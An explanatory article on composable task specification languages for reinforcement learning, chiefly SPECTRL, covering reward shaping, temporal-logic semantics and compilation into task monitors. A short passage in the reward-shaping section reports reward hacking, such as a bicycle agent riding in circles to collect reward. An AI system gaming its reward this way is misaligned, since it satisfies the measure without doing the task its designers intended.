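# Composable task specification languages for reinforcement learning: reach, avoid, sequence and choice

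## Rewards, states and tasks that need memory

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the agent receives as it acts, and somebody has to write the program that computes it. That program may be one line long for a simple task, but it is much harder to write for a task with several stages and several prohibitions, and a small mistake in it can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. With a task specification language, the user instead describes the task with a few operators (reach this, avoid that, do this and then that, do either), and a compiler turns the description into a reward and a record of progress.

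*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2019) introduced one such language, SPECTRL. In its running example, a robot must reach a location q, then a location p, while avoiding an obstacle O and keeping its fuel above zero.

### The robot's task as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For the robot, a state consists of its position and its remaining fuel, and an action is a movement. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

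A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. The simplest kind depends only on the current state. In his doctoral thesis, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan (2023) calls such a policy positional, and uses "policy" alone for any rule that maps the whole history so far to a probability for each action. Running a policy from the starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of states and actions, which some papers call a "run" or "rollout". The horizon H is the number of steps after which the trajectory ends. The learning algorithm does not know P and can only put the robot, or a simulation of it, back at the start, try actions and see where they lead.

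A reward function gives a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition, and the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total. It often multiplies the reward at step i by γⁱ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that early rewards count for more than late ones. The robot's owner instead cares about the satisfaction probability, which is the chance that a trajectory goes to q and then to p without entering O or running out of fuel. A hand-designed reward is good if the policy that earns the most reward also has the highest satisfaction probability, but this condition can fail in several ways.

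### Writing the reward by hand

The most obvious problem is combining several aims in one number. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) give two typical hand-designed rewards for a simulated arm that must reach a goal and avoid two obstacles. One is −c₁ times the distance to the goal, plus c₂ times the summed distances to the obstacles, and the designer has to choose c₁ and c₂. The robot with the fuel tank would need a third weight, which would set how many metres of progress a litre of fuel is worth. No value is right, because the owner never meant to trade fuel for progress, only to keep the fuel above zero for the whole trip.

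Their other reward drops the distances and gives +5 for each step within 0.2 of the goal, −2 for each step inside an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. The simulated arm can pass through obstacles, so the penalty discourages collisions but doesn't prevent them. If a path through an obstacle spends two steps inside it and reaches the goal one step sooner, it loses 4 and gains 5, so the policy with the highest total reward takes it. A heavier penalty rules out this shortcut but not one that saves more steps, and a penalty heavy enough to rule out every shortcut can keep a partly trained arm away from the whole region around the obstacles.

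When goals must be reached in order, the designer needs a record of what has already happened, and the reward has to switch when that record changes. For example, a reward for being near q has to stop once the robot has been to q, or the robot will stay there. In a harder task, where the arm must visit three goals in a fixed order, Li and colleagues had to add a state vector that records the goals already visited, so that the hand-designed reward could draw the arm to the next goal and push it away from the other two.

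The designer can give a reward of 1 to a trajectory that completes the task and 0 to any other. This reward has no weights to get wrong, and its expected value is exactly the satisfaction probability. But a robot that begins by moving more or less at random will almost never reach q and then p with fuel to spare, so nearly every attempt scores 0, with no partial credit for coming close. Rewards like this are called sparse, and *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) still gives sparse reward as the reason learning from formal specifications is hard.

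Reward shaping adds partial credit to make learning faster. Careless shaping changes the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives a toy example of the same problem. Every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1. With no limit on the number of steps, the agent can repeat the pair until it has collected more reward than it would get by reaching the goal.

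The slides explain a remedy that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had worked out. Give every state a potential Φ(s), a number that rises as the state gets closer to success, and add to each transition only the difference

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1 these differences cancel along a path, except at its two ends, so a loop earns no extra reward. If the potential in the toy problem rises by 3 with each place, the step forward earns 2 and the step back earns −4. The round trip earns −2, the same as without the added reward. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, any other form of added reward may make a worse policy look best.

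One of their test problems has the same structure as the robot's task. An agent on a grid must pick up numbered flags in order and then go to a final square. The potential they tried is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed to go straight to the final square. Each flag raises the potential by t/5. Someone still had to devise this formula for that grid and add n to the state.

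The bicycle's behavior is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent learns to collect the reward without achieving the objective. Another example is a cleaning robot that makes messes because it earns a reward for each one it cleans up.

### Why the current state is not enough

Like the reward, the policy needs a record of what has happened so far. In one of the navigation tasks that Jothimurugan and colleagues used, the right action at the point (5, 0) depends on whether the robot has already visited (5, 10). A robot that has been there is finished and should stay at (5, 0), while one that has not should head for (5, 10). A positional policy has a single rule for each state, so it cannot be right in both cases, however long it trains.

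The fuel gauge is not a reliable record of whether the robot has been to q, even though the trip burns fuel. A robot that wandered off to one side and came back can have exactly as much fuel left as one that went to q. The two robots are then in the same state, with the same position and fuel, but need different actions.

A task like this is non-Markovian because the right action depends on earlier events as well as the current state. The robot's movements are still Markovian; only the goal depends on earlier events. *DeepDFA* (2026) gives another example, a grid world modelled on Minecraft. The agent sees a picture of the grid that shows which item, if any, it is standing on, but not which items it has already visited.

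Letting the policy see the entire history would solve the problem in principle, but the history grows with every step. For the robot, one extra bit that records whether it has been to q is enough. With that bit added, the right action again depends only on the enlarged state, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes this enlargement as the minimal memory that such a task needs. Working out the extra bits by hand is tedious when a task has ten stages and some branches, so there needs to be another way to get them.

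### Finite automata, "eventually" and "always"

A finite automaton is a simple model of memory. It has a finite set of states, separate from the robot's, and a table of transitions between them. It reads a sequence of symbols one at a time, changes state after each according to the table, and accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. For the robot, the symbol at each step is the set of predicates that hold there, where a predicate is a condition that is true or false of a single state, such as "within distance 1 of q". Four automaton states are enough for this task. The automaton starts in "q not yet reached", moves to "q reached, p still to come" when the robot gets near q, and then moves to "done", the accepting state, when the robot gets near p. If the robot ever enters O or runs out of fuel, the automaton moves to "failed" and stays there.

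Temporal logic is a notation for conditions on whole sequences of states. Its most widely used version, linear temporal logic, dates from a 1977 paper by Pnueli. The operator "eventually" requires a condition to hold at some step, now or later, so "eventually near q" is true of every trajectory that passes near q. "Eventually near q, and eventually near p" does not fix an order, and a robot that starts at p satisfies the second half before it has moved. Nesting one "eventually" inside the other, as in "eventually (near q, and from then on eventually near p)", requires the robot to be near q and then near p, as its owner intends.

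The operator "always" requires a condition to hold at every step from the current one onwards. "Always outside O" fails as soon as the robot spends one step inside the obstacle, whatever it does afterwards. "Always b" means the same as "not eventually not b". A single step where the condition holds is enough to satisfy "eventually", but "always" can be confirmed only when the trajectory ends. SPECTRL has its own versions of "eventually" and "always", with the keywords *achieve* and *ensuring*.

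Every formula of linear temporal logic has an equivalent automaton, so a user can write the formula and have an algorithm construct the automaton's states and transitions. Formulas about behaviour that never ends need a kind of automaton that handles infinite sequences.

### From TLTL to SPECTRL

By 2014 researchers had combined temporal logic with reinforcement learning, mostly for problems with finitely many states. In 2016 Li and colleagues did so with continuous states and actions, by their own account for the first time. In their language, Truncated Linear Temporal Logic (TLTL), the user writes a formula over predicates of the form f(s) < c, for instance "distance to the goal below 0.2". The reward is computed automatically from the formula and measures how well the trajectory satisfies it. Predicates measured on different scales can mask each other, so the user still has to normalise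 them by hand, as Li and colleagues did. They built no automaton. The reward is available only once the trajectory is over, and the policy has no record of finished stages. Its parameters do change from one time step to the next, so it can act differently at the same place early and late in a run.

In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2018), the user supplies the automaton directly. A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs a reward function each time it changes state. The user writes the states, transitions and reward functions, along with a labelling function that detects events such as "at the coffee machine" from the environment's state. In one example, an agent must bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine changes state when the agent picks up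 the coffee, gives a reward of 1 when the coffee reaches the office, and enters a dead-end state if a decoration breaks. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that somebody has to program the reward anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent.

The reward depends only on the combined state of the environment and the machine, which solves the memory problem within limits. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) shows that a machine with one state can express any reward that depends only on the current transition, and that larger machines can express history-dependent rewards as long as regular expressions can tell the relevant histories apart. They cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count of the agent's visits to a place. Other researchers have generated reward machines from temporal formulas so that users don't have to draw them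 by hand, but Jothimurugan points out that machines made this way give sparse rewards.

SPECTRL (2019) combines formulas with automata. The user writes a formula and, for each basic predicate, supplies two functions of the state. One returns true or false, and the other returns a number that is positive exactly when the predicate holds. For "reach q", the number can be 1 minus the distance to q. The compiler builds the automaton, adds registers that store such numbers, and computes the shaped reward. Users can change the compilation if they dislike the result. They no longer set weights like c₁ and c₂, but someone must still choose the scale of each number, which determines whether a metre from q counts as much as a litre in the tank.

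## What the operators mean

A SPECTRL specification uses four operators to combine predicates on single states into a condition on a whole trajectory. The operators have short definitions, but some specifications that look right in English mean something else under those definitions.

### Grammar and Boolean semantics

The user starts with basic, or atomic, predicates. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* mostly uses two kinds. `reach x` holds when each coordinate of the robot's position differs from the matching coordinate of the point x by less than 1. `avoid O` holds when the robot is outside the region O. The user can combine predicates with "and" (∧) or "or" (∨), as in `avoid O ∧ fuel > 0`. The language has no "not" operator for predicates, but the user can always write another atomic predicate that holds exactly where the first one fails.

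If a stands for an atomic predicate, b for any predicate and φ for a specification, this is the whole grammar, with vertical bars between the alternatives:

`b ::= a | b₁ ∧ b₂ | b₁ ∨ b₂`

`φ ::= achieve b | φ₁ ensuring b | φ₁ ; φ₂ | φ₁ or φ₂`

The Boolean semantics is the rule that settles whether a trajectory satisfies a specification. For a trajectory with states s₀, s₁, …, sₜ, Jothimurugan gives the operators these meanings in his thesis:

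- `achieve b` is true if b holds in at least one of the states.
- `φ ensuring b` is true if φ is true of the trajectory and b holds in every state.
- `φ₁ ; φ₂` is true if the trajectory can be cut in two after some step i, so that φ₁ is true of s₀ to sᵢ and φ₂ is true of sᵢ₊₁ to sₜ.
- `φ₁ or φ₂` is true if φ₁ is true of the trajectory, or φ₂ is, or both are.

The 2019 definitions differ in leaving out the final state, so a robot that first reaches p on its last step fails. In both versions, each state falls on only one side of the cut, so a robot that spends a single step near both q and p has not done "q, then p".

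### The robot's trip, step by step

The specification for the robot with the fuel tank is

`achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0)`

Here `achieve (reach q; reach p)` is short for `achieve reach q; achieve reach p`, and the `ensuring` part covers both stages. Suppose that q is the point (0, 4), p is (4, 0), and O is the square with corners at (1, 1) and (3, 3). One possible trajectory has eight states:

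| Step | Position | Fuel | reach q | reach p | avoid O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 7 | no | no | yes |
| 1 | (0, 2) | 6 | no | no | yes |
| 2 | (0, 4) | 5 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | (2, 4) | 4 | no | no | yes |
| 4 | (4, 4) | 3 | no | no | yes |
| 5 | (4, 2) | 2 | no | no | yes |
| 6 | (4, 0) | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 7 | (4, 0) | 1 | no | yes | yes |

The sequence needs a cut with q before it and p after it. A cut after step 2 works, because steps 0 to 2 include a state near q and steps 3 to 7 include a state near p. Cuts after steps 3 to 6 also work, but one is enough. The `ensuring` part is true because the robot is outside O and has fuel at all eight steps, so the whole specification is true.

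Now suppose that the robot drives into O at step 7, after it has reached p. The specification is false of all eight states together, because `ensuring` applies to every state, but it is true of the first seven. Whether the robot satisfies the specification depends on how long the task lasts. Jothimurugan's main definition fixes a horizon H and evaluates the trajectory up to that step, so the robot has to avoid O through step H. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), which covers the abstract-graph method, uses infinite trajectories and counts one as satisfying the specification if any finite beginning of it does. Under that definition, the robot can hit O after reaching p and still satisfy the specification.

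The definitions also don't cover what happens between two steps. A robot that moves from (0.5, 2) to (2, 0.5) in one step cuts across a corner of O, but `avoid O` holds in both states.

### Order, scope and choice

`reach q; reach p` does not forbid an early visit to p. A trajectory that visits p, then q, then p again satisfies it, since the cut can fall after q. Nor does the robot have to stay at p afterwards. This is often what the user wants. In one use that the 2019 paper suggests, a quadcopter flies off to take a photograph at q and returns to its owner at p. It probably takes off from beside the owner, so a ban on being near p before q would make the task impossible from the first step. A user who does need the ban has to write it:

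`(achieve reach q ensuring avoid P); achieve reach p`

where P is the region near p. For the same reason, a robot that starts near q has already satisfied `achieve reach q` at step 0. A related language has a stricter rule. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions*, combine subgoals with "then", "or" and "and", and a subgoal counts only if it is false in the first state of its stretch and true in the last.

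The position of `ensuring` matters too. `(reach q; reach p) ensuring avoid O` protects the whole trip. `(reach q ensuring avoid O); reach p` protects it only as far as the cut, so after q the robot can drive straight through the obstacle to p. (Here and below, `reach q` inside a specification is short for `achieve reach q`.)

A constraint on the later stage is even easier to get wrong. Suppose the robot picks up a glass at q and must then drive slowly to p. The specification `reach q; (reach p ensuring slow)` lets the robot drive fast for most of the trip and slow down only as it arrives at p, because the cut between the two stages can fall at any step after the visit to q, including the step just before arrival. If the state includes whether the robot is carrying the glass, a single constraint on the whole trip, `ensuring (slow ∨ empty-handed)`, prevents this.

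Choices need brackets when they are combined with sequences. One of the 2019 test tasks, `reach (5,10) or reach (10,0); reach (10,10)`, has none, and the grammar does not settle how to read it. If the choice is grouped first, the robot goes to either of the first two points and then to (10, 10). If the semicolon binds more tightly, the robot can finish by going to (5, 10) alone. The first reading is presumably the intended one. Jothimurugan and his colleagues used the same pattern again in 2021, when an agent had to go to one of two corner rooms and then to a third.

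`(A or B); C` and `(A; C) or (B; C)` are true of the same trajectories, so when both options end in the same goal, the user can write the shorter first form. But `(A or B); (C or D)` differs from `(A; C) or (B; D)`, because only the first allows A followed by D. If A and B are picking up two parcels, and C and D are reaching their respective addresses, the first specification allows the robot to deliver a parcel to the wrong house.

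### Three goals in order, in TLTL and in SPECTRL

TLTL, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2016, has many more operators. A formula combines predicates with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "implies" (⇒), "eventually" (◇), "always" (□), "next" (○), "until" (U) and "then" (T). "φ U ψ" requires ψ to hold at some point and φ to hold at every step before that. "φ T ψ" is weaker because φ has to hold only once before ψ does.

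Li and colleagues chose their operators based on what they thought robots needed. They rejected Signal Temporal Logic, a common logic for continuous signals, because every temporal operator in it requires a time limit. Someone who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge would have to decide how long opening the door may take, and a limit the hardware can't meet would make a feasible task impossible. Li and colleagues also wanted formulas over numerical predicates and a numerical measure of satisfaction, which the usual finite version of linear temporal logic lacks.

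In their three-goal task, the arm must visit R, G and B in that order and avoid three obstacles. Write R for "within 0.2 of goal R", and likewise G and B, and write *clear* for "outside all the obstacles". The formula is then

(R T G T B) ∧ (¬(G ∨ B) U R) ∧ (¬B U G) ∧ □(R ⇒ ○□¬R) ∧ □(G ⇒ ○□¬G) ∧ □(B ⇒ ○□¬B) ∧ □ *clear*

Only the first clause requires the arm to visit all three goals in order. Like SPECTRL's semicolon, "then" on its own would accept an arm that went to B, R, G and B again. The next two clauses rule out early visits by forbidding G and B until the arm reaches R, and B until it reaches G. The three after that rule out revisits, and the last keeps the arm away from the obstacles.

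The SPECTRL version is much shorter:

`achieve (reach R; reach G; reach B) ensuring clear`

It keeps the order and the obstacles, and drops both the ban on early visits and the ban on revisits. A user who needs them can put them back, with a new predicate for staying away from each goal:

`(reach R ensuring (avoid G ∧ avoid B)); (reach G ensuring (avoid R ∧ avoid B)); (reach B ensuring (avoid R ∧ avoid G))`

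with `ensuring clear` around the whole. Now no goal can come early, and the arm cannot go back to a goal once it has moved on to the next one. It can still leave R and return to it before it heads for G. The TLTL formula forbids this, but its revisit clauses, read literally, also require the arm to be out of the goal region on the very next step after it arrives. Li and colleagues gloss the clause as "don't revisit goals", so they may not have meant to forbid a pause.

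So SPECTRL is shorter only when the extra requirements don't matter, and a user who leaves them out by accident gets no warning. The section on faulty specifications covers the mistakes people make with formulas.

### HPRS: wishes and priorities

In SPECTRL, a requirement is either binding at every step or absent. If a car's specification includes `ensuring speed ≤ 50`, then one step at 51 makes the whole trajectory a failure. Many real requirements are softer than this. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, proposed a language for them, which takes its name, HPRS, from the method. It has four operators, each applied to one predicate p:

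- `achieve p`: p holds at some step.
- `conquer p`: from some step on, p holds until the end of the episode.
- `ensure p`: p holds at every step.
- `encourage p`: p should hold as often as possible.

Under the Boolean semantics, `encourage` is true of every trajectory, so it affects the reward but never whether the agent has done its task.

A task is a set of such requirements in three ranks. Safety requirements (`ensure`) come first, the target (`achieve` or `conquer`) comes second, and comfort requirements (`encourage`) come last. In one example, a car on a race track has seven requirements. It must not touch the walls and it must complete a lap. It should also stay near the centre line, keep above a minimum speed and below a maximum one, steer gently and send smooth commands to the motors. In a tight bend, a car that always keeps above its minimum speed and never steers sharply will hit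 the wall. Safety ranks above comfort, so the car should brake or steer harder. The ranking can't resolve a conflict between two requirements of equal rank, such as two safety requirements.

The drawback is that a task must have exactly one target, and the language has no sequencing or choice. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025), a longer journal version, still presents the language as an extension of ones like SPECTRL, although the language lacks two of SPECTRL's four operators. The robot's trip to q and then p has two targets in order, so a user could write it only by encoding the order inside a single predicate.

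In the lap example, the target is `achieve L(s) = 1`, where L gives the fraction of the track that the car has covered since the start. But L is defined as a function of the car's position, which is the same before and after the lap. Under this definition, a car that reversed over the start line could score close to 1 without driving the lap. To rule this out, the state would have to record the car's progress, which is the kind of memory that SPECTRL's compiler is designed to supply.

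The existing language can express `conquer` as long as the horizon is fixed. If `anything` is a predicate that always holds, then `achieve anything; (reach q ensuring reach q)` requires the robot to stay near q for a last stretch of the trajectory.

### What SPECTRL leaves out

SPECTRL has no operator for negating a whole task. Suppose a hospital robot may visit the infectious ward and the kitchen, but must not go to the kitchen after visiting the ward. In TLTL, the user can write the forbidden sequence and negate it with ¬. In SPECTRL, the user has to describe the permitted trips, in which the robot stays out of the ward for a first stretch and out of the kitchen for the rest, and add options for trips where one of the stretches is empty.

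Such a rewriting doesn't always exist, because SPECTRL has no loops either. Every specification is equivalent to a choice between sequences with a fixed number of stages. The user can write out "recharge between any two visits to q" for two visits, or for ten, but not for however many the robot makes. The same is true of a patrol that alternates between q and p for as long as the robot is running.

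Conditionals are also missing, and `or` can't replace them because it lets the agent choose. With `reach lift or reach stairs`, the robot may take the stairs even when the lift works. Sometimes the user can add the condition by hand, as in `(reach lift ensuring lift-works) or (achieve lift-broken; reach stairs)`. When the robot itself brings about the condition, a sequence is often enough. Li and colleagues taught a real robot arm to put bread in a toaster, using a formula that required the gripper to stay closed until it reached the slot and to be open from the next step on. The SPECTRL sequence `(reach slot ensuring closed); (achieve open ensuring open)` is nearly equivalent, but it allows the arm to wait at the slot before letting go. A rule that applies every time, such as "whenever the bin is full, empty it before cleaning another room", needs a loop.

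The most awkward gap for ordinary errands is probably the lack of an "and" between tasks. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe SPECTRL as allowing conjunctions of subtasks, and Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, describe it as all Boolean and sequential combinations of reach-avoid tasks. The grammar that both papers print is narrower: ∧ joins predicates, which concern a single state. `achieve (reach q ∧ reach p)` asks the robot to be near q and p at the same moment. To get "visit q and p in either order", the user has to list both orders:

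`(reach q; reach p) or (reach p; reach q)`

Three places can be visited in six orders, five in 120, and ten in more than three and a half million. There are even more orders when each task has several stages, because the stages can be interleaved. "Collect a parcel and deliver it, and also fetch the post and file it" has six possible interleavings. Listing only the two in which the robot finishes one task before starting the other would rule out the sensible plan of collecting both things first.

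Luo and colleagues define "and" as completing the tasks one after another in any order, and *Learning Hidden Subgoals under Temporal Ordering Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same definition. Luo and colleagues' compiler builds one copy of a task's automaton for each combination of current task and set of finished tasks. It doesn't need to list every order, because the order in which the agent finished the earlier tasks no longer matters. For n tasks this takes n·2ⁿ⁻¹ copies, which is 80 for five tasks and 5,120 for ten. The number of copies grows much more slowly than the number of orders, but still exponentially.

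The meaning of their "and" also depends on bracketing. `wood and gold and coal` allows all six orders, but `(wood and gold) and coal` allows only four, because the agent has to finish the bracketed pair before or after the coal. Their "and" also does not allow interleaving between multi-stage tasks, so it would also reject the robot that collects both the parcel and the post first.

### A small part of linear temporal logic

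Linear temporal logic (LTL) allows "not", "and", "or", "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" in any combination. Its formulas are true or false of infinite sequences. LTLf is the same logic for finite sequences. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that a finite automaton can always check whether a sequence satisfies an LTLf formula.

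Every SPECTRL operator can be translated into temporal logic. `achieve` and `ensuring` correspond to "eventually" and "always", so only the semicolon needs care. `achieve b₁; achieve b₂` becomes "eventually (b₁, and next, eventually b₂)", with "next" included because the second task starts one step later. Jothimurugan therefore calls SPECTRL a fragment of LTLf, and Ambadkar and colleagues call it a "finitary" fragment of LTL.

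In Jothimurugan's thesis, a formula is finitary if there is some number H such that the first H steps of any trajectory settle whether the formula is true. SPECTRL meets this condition with a fixed horizon but not on infinite trajectories, because a robot that hasn't reached q after a million steps may still reach it later. An infinite trajectory can therefore succeed at some finite step, but there may be no step at which it has certainly failed.

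A SPECTRL specification cannot require behaviour that continues forever, because an endless trajectory satisfies it only if some finite beginning of that trajectory already does. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists some LTL formulas that do require such behaviour, including "always a" and "from some point on, always a". No finite beginning of a trajectory can confirm either formula, because a could fail at the next step.

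There are several arguments for keeping the language small. Jothimurugan argues that temporal logic was designed for systems that run forever, while in robotics it is often enough to describe behaviour over a fixed time, such as reaching a place within H steps. He also cites a result by Yang and colleagues that LTL formulas admit a standard learning guarantee only if they are finitary, which the section on proofs takes up. According to the 2019 paper, the restriction also made its reward shaping possible. Finally, the compiled form stays small. Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that the number of nodes in a specification's abstract graph grows at most in proportion to the specification's length. Adding an "and" like the one Luo and colleagues use would break this bound, at least with their construction.

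Reward shaping is a weaker reason to choose a restricted language over a general logic than it was in 2019. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* describes the standard method for full LTL. The method converts the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which can read infinite sequences, and adds the automaton's state to the environment's. Several newer methods use progress through that automaton to give denser rewards, so using a general logic no longer requires sparse rewards. These methods need access to the automaton's structure, but so does SPECTRL.

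The main argument for a general logic is that it can express tasks the small one can't. *HypRL* (2025) lists SPECTRL's limited expressiveness as a shortcoming and uses a richer logic that can compare several trajectories. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well agents generalise across specifications, uses LTL with negation and "until". *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (2026) still specifies its long tasks with SPECTRL's four operators from 2019.

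A robot with a time limit and a list of places to visit would not need most of what LTL adds. SPECTRL's lack of an "and" operator is a more serious problem, because it affects the finite tasks that SPECTRL is meant for. Describing a patrol, or a rule that must hold every time something happens, requires LTL or an automaton with loops.

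## Compiling a specification into a task monitor

SPECTRL's compiler turns a specification into a task monitor, an automaton that records which subtasks the robot has finished and how well it did them. The four-state automaton in the first section could record which subtasks were finished, but it could not distinguish a robot that cleared the obstacle by a metre from one that barely cleared it. A task monitor stores such distances in registers, which are variables that hold real numbers. Unlike the four-state automaton, it has no "failed" state, because a failure leaves a register at zero or below.

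### The parts of a monitor

Jothimurugan defines a task monitor as a tuple of nine parts, (Q, X, Σ, U, Δ, q₀, v₀, F, ρ):

- Q is a finite set of monitor states, which stand for stages of the task, and q₀ is the one where the monitor starts.
- X is a finite set of registers. A list v gives their current values, and v₀ gives their values at the start.
- Σ is a set of guards. A guard σ is a condition on the robot's state s and the register values v.
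- U is a set of updates. An update u computes new register values from s and v.
- Δ is a finite set of transitions. A transition (m, σ, u, m′) leads from monitor state m to m′, is open only when σ is true, and changes the registers according to u.
- F is the set of final monitor states, where the whole task counts as done.
- ρ is the reward for ending in a final state. It is a number that depends on the robot's state, the final state and the registers.

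In the examples, the monitor states have names like m₁ and m₂, because q is already a place on the map.

The robot and the monitor move together. If the robot is in state s and the monitor is in m with register values v, then the robot's action takes it to some s′ while the monitor takes an open transition to m′ and sets its registers to u(s, v). The new values depend on s, the state the robot is leaving, so the registers are one step behind the robot. This lag affects the exact wording of the theorem below.

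The numbers come from functions that the user supplies with each predicate. For `reach x`, the number is 1 minus the distance to x, where distance is the larger of the two coordinate differences. For `avoid O`, it is the distance to O, which is 0 inside the obstacle, and for `fuel > 0`, it is the amount of fuel. The value of `b₁ ∧ b₂` is the smaller of the two predicates' values, and that of `b₁ ∨ b₂` is the larger.

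### One rule for each operator

The compiler builds small monitors for the innermost parts of a specification and joins them, much as other compilers turn regular expressions into finite automata. Every monitor state has a self-loop that is always open, so the monitor can always stay in its current state.

`achieve b` produces two states and one register x, which starts at 0. The transition from the first state to the second can be taken when b holds, and it sets x to the value of b at that moment. The second state is final, and its reward is x.

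To compile `φ ensuring b`, the compiler adds a register x_b, but no states, to the monitor for φ. The register starts at infinity, and every transition, including self-loops, replaces x_b with the smaller of its old value and the current value of b, so x_b holds the lowest value of b so far. The final reward becomes the smaller of φ's reward and x_b. The guards inside φ don't change, so a robot that breaks the constraint can still go on through the stages, but its final reward cannot be positive because x_b never rises.

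Sequencing is the hardest of the four. To build `φ₁; φ₂`, the compiler adds transitions from each final state of the first monitor to every state that the second monitor can enter in one move from its initial state. These include the initial state itself, because it has a self-loop. If the compiler connected the final states only to the initial state, that transition would use up a step. If the robot reached q at step 3 and p at step 4, the monitor would use step 4 to enter the second monitor's initial state and miss the arrival at p.

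A transition joining φ₁'s monitor to φ₂'s can be taken when φ₁'s reward is positive and the guard on the second monitor's first transition is satisfied. It starts φ₂'s registers from their initial values and copies φ₁'s reward into a new register, x_R. The first monitor's final states are no longer final, and the reward for the whole sequence is the smaller of φ₂'s reward and x_R. The second task can overwrite the first task's registers because only φ₁'s reward is needed later, and x_R stores it.

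To compile `φ₁ or φ₂`, the compiler merges the initial states of the monitors for `φ₁` and `φ₂` into one and keeps both sets of registers. The merged state's self-loop updates both sets, because either option may have a constraint that applies from the first step. The monitor can leave the merged state by any transition that either original initial state had, and it then stays in that option's half.

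These rules keep monitors small. Each `achieve` adds two states, sequencing and `ensuring` add none, and each `or` removes one, so a specification that uses `achieve` n times has at most 2n monitor states. The longest navigation task that Jothimurugan and colleagues tested has five goals in a row and needs ten states.

### The robot's monitor

For `achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0)`, *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* shows a monitor with four states and four registers. The robot has not yet reached q in m₁ and has reached it in m₂. In m₃ the monitor has confirmed that the first stage succeeded, and the robot is on its way to p. The final state is m₄. Registers x₁ and x₂ start at 0 and record how close the robot came to q and p, while x₃ and x₄ start at infinity and record the smallest distance to O and the lowest fuel level.

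| Transition | Open when | Register change |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ → m₂ | near q | x₁ becomes 1 − distance to q |
| m₂ → m₃ | x₁, x₃ and x₄ are all positive | none |
| m₂ → m₄ | x₁, x₃ and x₄ are all positive, and near p | x₂ becomes 1 − distance to p |
| m₃ → m₄ | near p | x₂ becomes 1 − distance to p |

Every transition also updates x₃ and x₄, including the four self-loops. The reward in m₄ is the smallest of the four registers.

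Suppose again that q is (0, 4), p is (4, 0), and O is the square with corners at (1, 1) and (3, 3). The robot now has 8 units of fuel, and its path is a little less precise than the one in the previous section. It passes close to q before arriving there, cuts the corner above the obstacle, and stops just short of p. The table gives the register values after the monitor has read each state.

| Step | Position | Fuel | Distance to O | Transition | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
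|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 8 | 1 | m₁ → m₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | 7 | 1 | m₁ → m₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | (0, 3.2) | 6 | 1 | m₁ → m₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | (0, 4) | 5 | 1 | m₁ → m₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | (2, 3.5) | 4 | 0.5 | m₂ → m₃ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | (4, 4) | 3 | 1 | m₃ → m₃ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 6 | (4, 2) | 2 | 1 | m₃ → m₃ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 7 | (4, 0.2) | 1 | 1 | m₃ → m₄ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |

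The monitor ends in m₄ with a reward of 0.5, the distance by which the robot cleared the obstacle at step 4. If the robot had been inside O at that step, x₃ would have dropped to 0 and stayed there. The robot could still have reached p and the monitor could still have reached m₄, but the reward would have been 0.

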